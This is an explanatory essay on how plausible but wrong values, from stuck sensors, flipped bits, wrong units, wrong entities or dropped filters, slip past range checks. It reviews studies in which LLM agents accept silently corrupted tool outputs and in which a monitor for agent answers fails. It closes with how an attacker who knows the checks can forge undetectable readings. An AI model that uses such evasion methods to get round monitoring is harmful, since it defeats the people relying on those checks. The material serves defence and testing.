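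A stuck sensor passes the range check if its last value was plausible. Twenty identical readings in a row would be odd for a refrigerator that people keep opening, but the check tests one reading at a time. A stale reading passes for the same reason if the tool has lost its timestamp. *RITE* lists outdated values among its silent errors but doesn't test them, because the agents had no dated evidence to help recognize them.

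In the table's wrong-unit example, a hospital records a patient's weight of 150 pounds as 150 kg. A validator that accepts adult weights from 30 to 300 kg would miss this error for nearly every adult, since only those above 136 kg weigh more than 300 pounds. For a drug given at 2 mg per kilogram, an agent using the wrong weight would calculate a dose of 300 mg instead of 136 mg. Narrowing the range would help little, because some patients do weigh 150 kg.

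### One flipped bit

A range check seems like it should catch transmission errors, because they have nothing to do with the temperature. The DS18B20 stores a temperature in 16 bits. Eleven of them hold the magnitude in sixteenths of a degree, and the other five repeat the sign. A reading of 5.0 °C is 80 sixteenths, or 00001010000 in the eleven magnitude bits. The table shows the result of flipping each of these bits in turn, for a refrigerator at 5.0 °C and one at 12.0 °C.

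| Value of the flipped bit | Reading at 5.0 °C | Reading at 12.0 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 °C | 5.0625 | 12.0625 |
| 1/8 °C | 5.125 | 12.125 |
| 1/4 °C | 5.25 | 12.25 |
| 1/2 °C | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 °C | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| 2 °C | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| 4 °C | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 8 °C | 13.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 °C | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| 32 °C | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| 64 °C | 69.0 | 76.0 |

At 5.0 °C, ten of the eleven wrong readings lie between −20 and 45 °C, and the validator rejects only the reading of 69 °C. It therefore misses 91% of these errors, compared with 36% of corrupted readings spread evenly over the measuring range. A flipped sign bit is easier to catch. If the logger's software treats the 16 bits as one signed number, flipping any of the five sign bits gives a reading of either at least 133 °C or −2,043 °C, all outside the measuring range.

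Six of the ten readings that pass are still in the target range and change nothing. The other four (1, 13, 21 and 37 °C) cause false alarms, which send an employee to the refrigerator unnecessarily. The dangerous flips are in the right-hand column, where the refrigerator is at 12.0 °C. Two of the eleven flips there give readings of 8.0 and 4.0 °C, which the agent logs as normal. No choice of limits would exclude these two values, because any usable range has to include the target range.

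The sensor's checksum can expose any of these flips on the wire, but not one that happens later, in the logger's memory.

### How far wrong readings can move a result

Many tools return an average instead of a single reading. Suppose k of n readings are wrong, and all the true and false values lie between the limits L and U. Each wrong reading then differs from the true one by at most U − L, so the sum changes by at most k(U − L) and the average by at most

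k(U − L) / n

For the refrigerator, U − L is 65 °C. If the agent receives an average of 5.0 °C over a day's 48 readings and at most two of them are wrong, the true average is at most 7.7 °C. With three wrong readings, the bound rises to 9.1 °C and no longer rules out a warm refrigerator. The range check still makes the bound tighter. If the only limits were the sensor's measuring range, U − L would be 180 °C, and a single wrong reading would allow a true average as high as 8.75 °C.

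Keeping an average accurate is often the wrong goal. Suppose a refrigerator was at 5 °C for 18 readings over 12 hours and at 12 °C for six. If the sensor got stuck at 5 °C during the warm period, it would have recorded those six readings as 5 °C.

| | True readings | Readings received |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.75 °C | 5.0 °C |
| Highest reading | 12 °C | 5 °C |
| Time above 8 °C | About 3 hours | None |

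The average falls by only 1.75 °C, far less than the 16.25 °C that the formula allows for six wrong readings out of 24. The true average was already inside the target range, so an agent checking only the average would have missed the warm period even with perfect data. An agent checking the highest reading would have caught it with correct data, but the stuck sensor hides the high readings. Adding more correct readings shrinks the effect on the average but not on the maximum. If the refrigerator had been at 5 °C for the rest of the month, the six false readings would still hide the three hours that were too warm.

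Some in-range errors don't change any decision. In the shopping workflows that *RITE* uses, shifting a number into a neighbouring plausible range changed the final business result in 65.6% of cases, according to an LLM that compared the two outcomes. The other shifts typically had no effect because both values fell on the same side of a threshold. For example, average watch times of 64 and 77 seconds both exceed a limit of 60. Other kinds of error, such as a wrong product category or a similar but incorrect product, changed the result in at least 82.6% of cases.

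### Correct numbers that answer another question

When a tool returns the temperature of refrigerator 2 instead of refrigerator 3, the sensor, logger and database have all worked, every checksum matches, and the value is as plausible as the right one.

Dip and colleagues sent queries to 15 public research databases, first with the documented filter and then with plausible misspellings of its name. Ten ignored at least one misspelled filter and returned the unfiltered count with no error. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. iNaturalist, which collects sightings of plants and animals, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212. A range check on such a count would normally allow anything from zero to the size of the database, so it would accept the unfiltered count.

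Dip and colleagues then gave agents documentation for nine of these databases with one filter name slightly wrong. Seven open models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs, and three versions of GPT-5.6 did so in 57.8%. With correct documentation, the open models were right 92.1% of the time and the GPT-5.6 versions were right every time.

Other services return only part of the result. Six of the 14 databases that could be tested this way returned fewer records than the agent had requested, again with no error. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, give the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records". They audited 15 scientific tools and confirmed 91 silent failures. Missing data or fields accounted for 38 of the problems they recorded, and faulty searching, filtering or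 ranking for another 20. They were looking for suspected faults, so these numbers don't measure how often an ordinary query fails.

The agent's own request can also be wrong. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial services, distinguishes a "silent drop", where the service discards a filter, from a "semantic downgrade", where the caller weakens its own request to fit the options in the documentation. If the clinic's tool offers only "today" and "this week", the agent may choose "today" when it needs readings since yesterday evening. The tool then correctly returns 6.1 °C, and the agent misses the 11.0 °C reading from before midnight.

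These errors are hard to detect from the service's side. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 wrong answers that had got past their harness and found that a stricter consistency test would have caught eight. In 14 cases the agent had dropped one of its two conditions, and in 38 it had written a different query whose counts were consistent with each other, for instance by searching for plain words instead of a particular field.

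### One wrong argument

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how much damage a single wrong query does. The agents used simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. In half of the runs, a program intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with another valid one. It changed London to Manchester, swapped one patient's number for another's, or moved a date by 180 days. The tool then returned a correct result for the altered query, and the agent continued with the task. Each of these runs was paired with one in which the same model did the same task without interference.

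Gurram scored the answers with a program rather than a model or a person. Because the tools were simulated, the program could recompute what each one should have returned and compare the agent's calls and final answer with that. Over 1,085 pairs and seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% without interference to 74.5% with it. In the 376 pairs where the agent made at least one call and all its calls ran without an error, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents solved 277 of these 376 tasks without interference, and failed 186 of those 277 with it.

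The agents rarely recovered. In 286 pairs, the altered argument turned a correct result into a wrong one, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. Two models seemed unaffected only because they used the tools so little. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, executed no tool call in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so those runs had no argument to alter.

The error rate without interference was high, at 52.4%, partly because the models were older ones, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and the harness didn't tell them which parameters each tool accepted. A current model with proper tool descriptions would make fewer mistakes of its own. This experiment can't show whether such a model would also notice that it had received Manchester's weather.

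The wrong answers were also hard to spot afterwards. When three LLMs graded the same pairs by comparing each answer with a stored description of the task, the altered argument appeared to raise the error rate by only 2.5 points, not 22. With a simple text comparison, the answers appeared to improve slightly. The stored descriptions were phrases such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" and contained no correct values, so an answer with the wrong temperature could look correct.

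Gurram also tested a monitor, a program that withheld an agent's answer if the agent had made two failed calls or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 33.5% of answers. By the simple text comparison, this reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%, while withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced it to 37.1%. By the scoring program, the monitor did worse than chance. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, 100 of which the unmonitored agent had got wrong, while a random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers.

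The monitor did not help against the altered arguments. In a replay, its rule about failed calls fired on 3.2% of runs with a wrong argument and 3.5% of the same tasks without one. The altered call doesn't fail, and a tool really did return the temperature in Manchester.

### Plausible values in the middle of a task

*RITE* compares in-range errors with correct values and obvious failures. It takes recorded runs of real shopping workflows, changes one intermediate value, and hands the run to an agent to finish. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, completed 72 to 83% of tasks when the value was correct, 51 to 56% when the record contained an obvious failure, and 28 to 40% when it contained a plausible wrong value. Repeating the original call would always have produced the correct value.

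The agents noticed between 21 and 34% of the wrong values. This is well below the 58.8% that Kraishan reports for silent errors, but *RITE* counts an error as noticed only if the agent identifies the anomaly and acts on it. The agents noticed shifted numbers most often (34%) and categories at the wrong level of detail least often (10%). A wrong category is an ordinary word, so an agent has to remember the rest of the task to see that it is odd.

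*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a set of tests for what happens when an agent does check a tool's output. In each task, the agent uses tools to answer a question about a small table, such as which store had the highest revenue. The table usually has fewer than a dozen rows. In the corrupted version, a program lets the tool run normally and then edits its output, but leaves the table intact, so the agent can still find the correct answer by going back to the original rows.

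The edits cover most of the errors that a range check misses. Some multiply a result by a factor, convert it to another unit, use a different denominator or leave out a filter. Others put a value under the wrong name, swap the treatment and control groups, or give an outdated description of the columns. In the main experiment, a GPT model attempted 118 tasks in three agent frameworks.

| Framework | Solved, correct outputs | Solved, corrupted outputs | Fall in percentage points |
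|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 |

These drops understate the effect on an agent that receives a wrong value, because in 14 to 26% of the corrupted runs the agent never made a call that the program could edit, so it received only correct outputs. In 27 to 53% of the runs where it did receive a false value, depending on the framework, the agent adopted the value without noticing or checking anything.

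Tao and Yin also ran a smaller set of tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-35B. Average success across the models and frameworks varied considerably with the kind of edit.

| Edit to the tool output | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Result multiplied by a factor | 50% |
| Wrong name in a ranking | 58% |
| Value attached to the wrong name | 59% |
| Treatment and control groups exchanged | 59% |
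| Outdated description of the data | 65% |
| Evidence selected to support a wrong conclusion | 69% |
| Meanings of two columns exchanged | 96% |

The tasks differ between rows, so the order is only a rough guide. Still, no numerical limit can catch swapped names. If store B earned $450,000 and the tool attributes that to store A, the amount is still correct. If the tool swaps the labels of two refrigerators at the clinic, both temperatures are also real, but staff throw away the good vaccine and keep the spoiled one.

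People also have trouble with denominators. When Tao and Yin checked the reference answers to 60 numerical tasks, they found seven wrong values and two missing ties. They also discarded two questions about conversion rates because the questions didn't specify whether to divide by clicks or by the number of times an advertisement was shown, and the choice changed the winner. In one corrected answer, 615 conversions from 3,800 clicks give a rate of 16.2%. Dividing by 49,000 showings instead would give 1.3%, and both rates pass a check that a percentage lies between 0 and 100.

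### Checking against the same bad evidence

Tao and Yin next compared ways of running an agent a second time, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks. One method reran the task from the beginning and used the second answer. Another passed the first answer to the second run as an unverified claim to check. A third added a checklist to both runs, which covered valid ranges, filters, units, denominators, names, column meanings and timestamps.

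| Method | Solved, corrupted outputs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Run again from the beginning | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Check the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Check with the checklist | 97% | 40 seconds |

Using the checklist worked no better than trying again, although it named nearly every kind of error in the experiment. Checking without the checklist may have scored low partly because the scoring was automatic. On a separate set of 20 tasks, that method scored 80% with automatic scoring but 100% when two people read the answers.

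Rerunning the task worked so well because the program corrupted only one tool output per task. The tool usually returned correct values on the second run, as it would after a single flipped bit, so the agent didn't need to suspect an error.

Tao and Yin ran another experiment to separate the effect of the agent's effort from that of the evidence it receives. They used 24 questions about three public datasets, on penguins, cars and bicycle rentals. The tool returned each result three times, once as a number and twice as text. When all three were correct, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 24 questions correctly. When they changed only the number, it still got 20 right. When they changed all three to the same false value, 25% too high or too low, it got none right.

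Each question then went to a second stage, with two runs per condition. Some runs started from scratch, and others reviewed the record of the failed first attempt. Every run received a new tool result, either correct or false.

| | New result correct | New result false |
|---|---|---|
| Start afresh | 48 of 48 right | 0 of 48 right |
| Review the first attempt | 47 of 48 right | 0 of 48 right |

The original rows stayed intact, and only the one query gave a false result. An agent that doubted an average could have requested the sum and the count and divided them, but none of the 96 runs with a false result successfully made such a query. The experiment was limited to one small model and six requests per stage, and it supplied the repeated query automatically. But the difference between 95 correct answers and none came entirely from the tool's output, and whether the agent was reviewing or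 starting again made almost no difference.

In a last test, the program could corrupt every relevant output, with a probability between 25 and 100%. Across 1,572 runs, Tao and Yin found 101 in which the agent made a genuine new check and then adopted the false answer anyway. In 78 of the 101, every check had itself returned corrupted evidence, and the software could identify the correct answer among the results in only one of the remaining 23. Likewise, if the refrigerator agent queried a stuck sensor again, the repeated 5.0 °C would seem to confirm the wrong reading.

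## Which further checks can catch an in-range error?

Rereading a stuck sensor returns the same value, so a useful check has to compare the reading with something else. The table lists six such checks, starting with those that need the least extra information.

| Check | Extra information | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change | The last accepted reading | Flipped bit, sudden switch to another refrigerator | Bias, slow drift |
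| Flat line | The last dozen or so readings | Stuck sensor | Any wrong value that keeps changing |
| Identity | Other fields in the output | Wrong unit, wrong denominator | Sensor errors that feed every field |
| Voting | Other sensors | Bias, drift or sticking in one sensor | Faults that most of the sensors share |
| Model residual | A model of the process and its inputs | Stuck sensor, stale reading, and drift if residuals accumulate | Errors smaller than the model's own |
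| Recomputation | The raw data | Wrong denominator, filter or conversion | Anything already wrong in the raw data |

### Earlier readings

A rate-of-change test accepts a new reading x only if

|x − x_last| ≤ m × k

where x_last is the last accepted reading, k is the number of half-hours since then, and m is the largest plausible change in half an hour. Suppose the clinic sets m to 3 °C. On the morning when a flipped bit turned 12.0 °C into 4.0 °C, the 08:30 reading might have been 10.6 °C. A drop of 6.6 °C in half an hour is too fast, so the validator rejects the 4.0 and the alert stays open. The correct 12.3 °C at 09:30 passes, because it is only 1.7 °C above the last accepted reading. If the validator had compared it with the rejected 4.0, it would have rejected the correct reading as well.

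The limit has to grow with time, or one wrongly accepted reading could make the validator reject every correct one after it. But a growing limit eventually allows a persistent error through. Suppose refrigerator 3 is at 11.6 °C and the tool starts returning 4.6 °C from refrigerator 2. The difference is 7 °C, so the validator rejects the first two readings, when the limit is 3 °C and then 6 °C. Someone has to investigate before the third reading, which the validator will accept because the limit will be 9 °C.

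A bias never changes, and a drift of 0.01 °C a day amounts to about 0.0002 °C per half-hour, so both pass a rate-of-change test. A stuck sensor also passes, but a flat-line test can catch it by raising an alarm after a set number of identical readings. If a working sensor repeats its previous reading half the time, independently, the chance that any given reading completes a run of 12 identical ones is 1 in 2,048, or about nine false alarms a year. Requiring 20 identical readings reduces this to about one in 30 years, but delays the alarm from five and a half hours after the first identical reading to nine and a half. The test also depends on the DS18B20's fine steps. If the database rounds to whole degrees, a healthy refrigerator may show 5 °C all night and set off a false alarm.

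### Delta checks in hospital laboratories

Laboratories use a similar test called a delta check, which compares a patient's new result with the previous one. Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed it in 1974 to find misidentified specimens, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*. A mislabelled blood tube is a wrong-entity error because the laboratory measures the blood correctly but reports the result for the wrong patient. A delta check would also catch the weight of 150 pounds recorded as 150 kg if the patient's last recorded weight was 68 kg.

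Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, tested delta checks on real errors from a Barcelona hospital. For each substance, they set limits that flagged the 5% largest rises and the 5% largest falls in a year of results. They applied these limits to 43 wrong reports, 12 from mislabelled tubes and 31 from samples contaminated by an intravenous drip. The limits for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, caught 10 of the 12 mislabelled samples, and the limits for glucose caught three. Together, the limits for five substances caught all 43 errors.

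But if each of the five limits independently flagged 10% of correct results, 41% of correct reports would contain at least one false alarm. The laboratory's staff had also already found the 43 errors, so these may have been easier to catch than the errors nobody noticed.

A program can weigh several changes together instead of flagging each one separately. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues trained such a program on blood counts from a German hospital in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (2025). They simulated errors by swapping samples between patients on the same ward within 24 hours. The program caught 74.5% of the swaps using only the change in average red-cell volume. To estimate how many alarms would be real, they assumed that 1 in 200 samples was mislabelled and adjusted the program to catch 80% of them.

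| Values compared | Alarms that are real | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 19.3% | 1.7% |

Even with six values, about four in five alarms would be false. Sürmeli and colleagues warn that this may not be good enough for clinical use.

Many false alarms come from patients whose results really have changed. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used a creatinine limit of 19%, calculated from published figures for normal variation within a person. The limit was supposed to reject at most 1% of correct results, but 17% of results exceeded it in a week of hospital data with no added errors. A clinic that chose m from a refrigerator's quiet nights could make the same mistake, since deliveries and breakdowns also cause real jumps.

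### Other fields in the same output

An identity is an equation that several fields must satisfy. If the refrigerator's database has both a Celsius and a Fahrenheit column, then

F = 1.8 × C + 32

must hold in every row. If the logger's software writes 41 into both columns, the row fails, because 41 °C is 105.8 °F. An identity can also expose the tool that divided by 48 instead of 24, because the six warm readings and the 18 others add up to 24. But if a drifting sensor reads 7.0 °C in a refrigerator at 9.0 °C, the row will contain 7.0 °C and 44.6 °F, which agree perfectly.

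Company accounts contain many identities. For example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and net income must be the same in the income statement and the cash flow statement. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, took the accounts of 43 large US companies and made altered copies, each with one wrong number. Most errors were between 0.5 and 20%. A program that checked 15 identities caught 52.8% of the errors. It raised no false alarms, partly because Panda had prepared the original accounts so that these identities held exactly.

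With a tolerance of 0.01%, whether the program caught an error depended on whether the altered field appeared in one of the identities, and hardly at all on the size of the error. The program caught every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 14.2% of errors in comparisons between years. Loosening the tolerance to 5% reduced the overall detection rate to 21.5%. For small errors, an identity check with a tight tolerance is therefore clearly better than a range check, but only for the fields it covers.

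With more identities, 30 in total, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts. Some of the new identities assumed that the data were complete, for instance that a company's spending on equipment was its only investment. Similarly, a rule that the numbers of warm and cold refrigerator readings in a day must add up to 48 would fail whenever a reading was missing.

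Language models made the same mistake. Panda gave LLMs 43 correct and 62 altered sets of accounts and a checklist of relationships to test. Nine of the 14 complete runs, including those with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 95 to 100% of the correct accounts as wrong. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the arithmetic was right, but the model had treated items missing from a simplified statement as errors. The checklist may have encouraged this, because some of its formulas were simplified too.

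Claude Sonnet 4 classified all 105 correctly, partly because some altered numbers had decimals in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded those numbers, the model caught 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms.

### Other sensors

Suppose the clinic adds two sensors to the refrigerator, and the three now read 5.1, 5.3 and 12.0 °C. A common voting rule takes the median, which is 5.3 °C. The three readings alone are not enough to determine whether that is right.

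| What has happened | Is the median right? |
|---|---|
| The third sensor is broken | Yes |
| The first two sensors are beside the cold air vent, and the third is beside the vaccine | No |
| The refrigerator is at 12 °C, and the first two sensors share a logger that is repeating old values | No |

Taking the median of the three readings excludes one bad reading, but it can also exclude the only correct one, for example when the other two sensors share a fault. The average is no better, because 7.5 °C is inside the target range and doesn't show that the sensors disagree. The tool should return all three readings, and the agent should alert staff if any of them is above 8 °C, because a warm refrigerator is worse than an unnecessary visit.

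Comparing instruments can reveal small biases that are hard to see in one instrument's results. *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program* reports that, in a laboratory measuring creatinine, comparisons between instruments detected a 6% offset 3.5 to 4.3 times as often as traditional monitoring of patient results. The comparisons also produced more false alarms.

### Qantas Flight 72

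On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down, although two of its three air-data units were working normally. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's official accident report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how false values from the third unit got through a plausibility filter. The values were for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The faulty unit occasionally sent false values marked as valid, probably because it was labelling one quantity's value as another's.

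The flight control computers compared the three units 25 times a second. If one stayed too far from the median for more than a second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight. They used the median in their calculations for most quantities, but not for angle of attack, because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could give a similar wrong value, and the median would be wrong even if sensor 1 was right. The computers therefore averaged units 1 and 2 and filtered the result as follows.

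1. In normal operation, they limited how fast the average could change.
2. If unit 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, they ignored both current values and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted one new average without limiting its change or comparing the three units.
4. They then returned to normal operation.

A single short spike did no harm because it was over by step 3. On Flight 72, a second spike was present at that moment. In the manufacturer's reconstruction, unit 1 reported 50.6° and unit 2 reported the correct 2.3°, averaging about 26°. The computers would have switched off their stall protection if the average had been outside −10 to 30°. The false 50.6° was outside that range, but averaging it with the correct value gave a result inside it.

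The computers responded to the apparent stall by pushing the nose down, which threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours. Airbus has since redesigned the filter so that false data from one unit cannot affect it, according to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*.

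The refrigerator's validator could have the same weakness when it starts accepting readings again. It should require the first reading after a rejection to pass every test, and it should test individual readings before averaging them.

### A model of the process

A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value that a model or other measurements predict. Let z be the list of measurements, x the unknown true quantities, H the matrix that converts true quantities into expected measurements, and e the errors:

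z = Hx + e

The estimate of x that minimizes the sum of the squared differences is

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

and the residual is

r = z − Hx̂

The validator raises an alarm if ‖r‖, the square root of the sum of the squared residuals, exceeds a threshold τ.

With three sensors in one refrigerator, x is a single temperature and H is a column of three ones, so x̂ is the average, 7.47 °C. The residuals are −2.37, −2.17 and 4.53 °C, and ‖r‖ is 5.55 °C. If working sensors had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.17 °C, ‖r‖ would exceed 0.62 °C only once in 1,000 readings. Some shelves really are warmer than others, so the clinic would need a higher τ, but 5.55 °C would still trigger an alarm.

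Some algebra shows what the test misses. If P = H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ, then PH = H, and

r = (I − P)(Hx + e) = (I − P)e

where I is the identity matrix. Any error of the form e = Hc therefore leaves the residual unchanged, a gap that an attacker can use deliberately. For the three sensors, this means that the same bias in all of them is invisible. With one sensor and one unknown temperature, the residual is always zero, and the test is useless without another equation.

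Physics can supply that equation. Suppose that without cooling, the temperature gap between the refrigerator and the room shrinks by 10% every half-hour. In a room at 25 °C, a refrigerator at 5.0 °C should reach 7.0 °C after half an hour and 8.8 °C after an hour. If a power meter shows that the compressor has been off for an hour and the agent still receives 5.0 °C, the residual is −3.8 °C. The agent can therefore detect a stuck sensor or stale reading within an hour, much sooner than with the flat-line test. It can't detect a bias of half a degree this way, because an open door or a new delivery can make the prediction wrong by more than that.

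### Adding up small residuals

A drifting sensor may produce residuals that are individually too small to trigger an alarm but remain large for days. A cumulative-sum test adds up the excess:

S = max(0, S + |r| − κ)

Here κ is an allowance for ordinary error, and S starts at zero. Suppose the clinic compares the sensor once a day with a temperature predicted from the compressor's power use. A single residual above 1.0 °C triggers an alarm. The cumulative test uses κ = 0.3 °C and the same alarm threshold for S.

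| Day | \|r\| (°C) | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.4 (alarm) |

No single residual reaches 1.0 °C, but the cumulative test raises an alarm on day 8. For the sensor that loses 0.01 °C a day, ignoring noise, the cumulative test would raise an alarm on day 44, when the error is 0.44 °C. The single-residual test would not raise one until day 101.

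The clinic has to set κ above the average |r| of a healthy sensor, or S will keep growing when nothing is wrong. The prediction also has to be independent of the drifting sensor, because a model that the clinic refits every week to that sensor's readings will learn the drift and predict it.

The laboratory method of Yilmaz and colleagues is similar but counts failed delta checks instead of adding residuals. It subtracts the number of excessive falls from the number of excessive rises among the latest 20 patients with earlier results. It raises an alarm if the difference is above 35% or below −30% of the patients three times in a row. When they added a 15% error to every creatinine result, the method detected a positive error after a median of 34 patients and a negative one after 29. It caught 96% of the errors but also raised an alarm in eight of 55 batches without errors. The delta check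 was therefore useful for finding a fault that affected every patient, even though it wrongly flagged 17% of individual results.

### Language models as judges of alarms

Tight residual limits catch smaller errors but raise more false alarms, which an LLM could help separate from real faults. *AIVV* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle. A small neural network predicted the vehicle's heading, and a fixed rule flagged any reading whose residual exceeded a limit. Three LLMs with different roles then voted on whether the flagged reading was a real fault. If they decided it was not, two more LLMs could retrain the predictor or adjust its limit. The paper measured the share of 75 runs in which the system correctly identified the fault.

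| System | Hovering | Back-and-forth survey | Complex mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual rule alone | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| With the LLMs' vote | 99% | 80% | 73% |
| With the vote and retraining | 100% | 89% | 93% |

The vote clearly helped with false alarms caused by noise and sharp turns. But the LLMs saw only readings that the rule had already flagged, so they could not catch an error that the rule missed. The inserted faults were also obvious, either a large spike or a heading that ran out of control. The gains depended on which model had which role. When Kwon and colleagues rotated the same five models through the roles, success fell from 100% to between 44% and 56% in three of four arrangements.

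Retraining could be risky when readings drift slowly. The system keeps a retrained predictor if it no longer flags the disputed reading, and a predictor that had learned to predict the drift would pass that test.

Having a person supervise the alarms may not help either. In *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?*, laboratory staff supervised a model that looked for mislabelled blood samples. The staff and the model together classified 81.2% of 510 sets of results correctly, compared with 92.5% for the model alone. The refrigerator's staff would do better to open the door and use another thermometer than to study the numbers.

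### Recomputing from the raw data

If a tool returns a summary, the validator can recalculate it from the stored readings. For the refrigerator, it would fetch the 24 rows, count the six above 8 °C and get 25% instead of the tool's 12.5%. It would also find a missing value that the tool had treated as zero. If the logger stores the sensor's original count as well as the temperature, the validator can divide the count by 16 and detect a faulty conversion.

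The second calculation needs separate code, because calling the same function as the tool would repeat the same mistake. It also has to start from the clinic's own instruction, with the start time written into it, rather than from the agent's query. The agent mistakenly asked for today's highest temperature, so recomputing that query would only confirm the 6.1 °C and miss the 11.0 °C from before midnight.

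Recomputing a result can't correct errors in the rows it uses. Tao and Yin showed with their agents that a new check needs clean evidence, but a drifting sensor produces thousands of rows that are all wrong in the same direction.

### Why independence matters more than the number of checks

If each sensor is wrong in 1% of readings, independently of the others, the median of three can be wrong only when at least two are wrong. This happens in 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, of cases. A shared cause, such as a bad software update, could also make all the sensors wrong in another 0.1% of readings.

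| Sensors | Median can be wrong, independent faults only | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

Going from three sensors to five cuts the risk from independent faults by a factor of about 30 but barely changes the total risk. Removing the shared cause from the three-sensor system would reduce it much more.

Flight 72 had this problem in its computers as well as its filter. Each computer had a second channel to check the first. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but both worked from the same specification. According to the ATSB, the channels disagreed only because they sampled the data at slightly different times. The disagreement made the first computer stop controlling the elevators, the surfaces that raise and lower the nose. A second computer took over with the same filter and the same false data, and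 it pushed the nose down again less than three minutes after the first pitch-down.

Checks can also share information in less obvious ways. Sürmeli and colleagues' blood-count program did no better with nine values than with six, and the analyser calculates three of the nine from the others. The three voters in the underwater-vehicle experiment were different models, but all relied on the same sensor data. One was also prompted to use another's findings as its main evidence, so those two votes were not independent.

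For the refrigerator, the rate, flat-line and identity tests all use one sensor's data. They take little effort and are worth running, but a constant bias passes all three. A second thermometer of a different make, with its own battery and logger and its probe beside the vaccine, would help more than several further tests on the first. The clinic should also calibrate the two thermometers against different references, because an error in a shared reference would give both the same bias.

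## What can an attacker do who knows the checks?

An employee who left the refrigerator door ajar overnight and knows the validator's limits can hide the mistake by reporting a false temperature that is sure to pass. Whether a faulty reading passes is a matter of chance. The sensor's power-up value of 85 fails only because it happens to be above the upper limit of 45, and a flipped bit passes or fails depending on its position. If corrupted readings were spread evenly over the sensor's measuring range, the validator would accept 36% of them.

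A pass multiplies the odds that a reading is wrong by roughly the miss rate. A careful attacker's false readings all pass, so the miss rate is 1 and tampering is as likely after a pass as before it. The range check still limits how far a few false readings can move an average, because that limit already allows for the worst values inside the range. But the limit doesn't stop the employee, who only has to replace 11.4 with 4.9.

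The possible damage depends on which parts of the system the attacker controls.

| The attacker controls | What the attacker can fake | What can still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | Any plausible temperature from that sensor | The other sensors |
| Every sensor | A false temperature on which all of them agree | A prediction from other data, such as the compressor's power use |
| The database | False readings with a matching history | The logger's signatures, or its own copy of the readings |
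| The quality flags | A clean record for a false reading, or a bad one for a true reading | Running the tests again on the values themselves |

An attacker's chance of passing the checks also depends on how much they know. One who knows only the plausible range might still fail the rate-of-change test by sending false readings that drop from 11.4 to 4.9 °C in half an hour. One who also knows the model the clinic uses to predict the refrigerator's temperature can keep every false reading close to the predicted one.

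### Shifting every sensor together

Operators of power grids estimate the state of the grid from many meters and use residuals to find the bad ones. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that some false data leave no trace in this test. In the notation used earlier for the residual test, the attacker adds the errors a = Hc to the measurements z, where c is any change to the true quantities. The new estimate and residual are

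x̂ₐ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

rₐ = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)

rₐ = z − Hx̂ = r

The estimate shifts by c and the residual does not change, because the attacker has reported the measurements that a different but possible state would have produced.

With three sensors in one refrigerator, a = Hc means adding the same number to each reading. Here the refrigerator is close to freezing, and an attacker raises all three readings by 2 °C.

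| | True readings | Falsified readings |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 °C | 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 °C |
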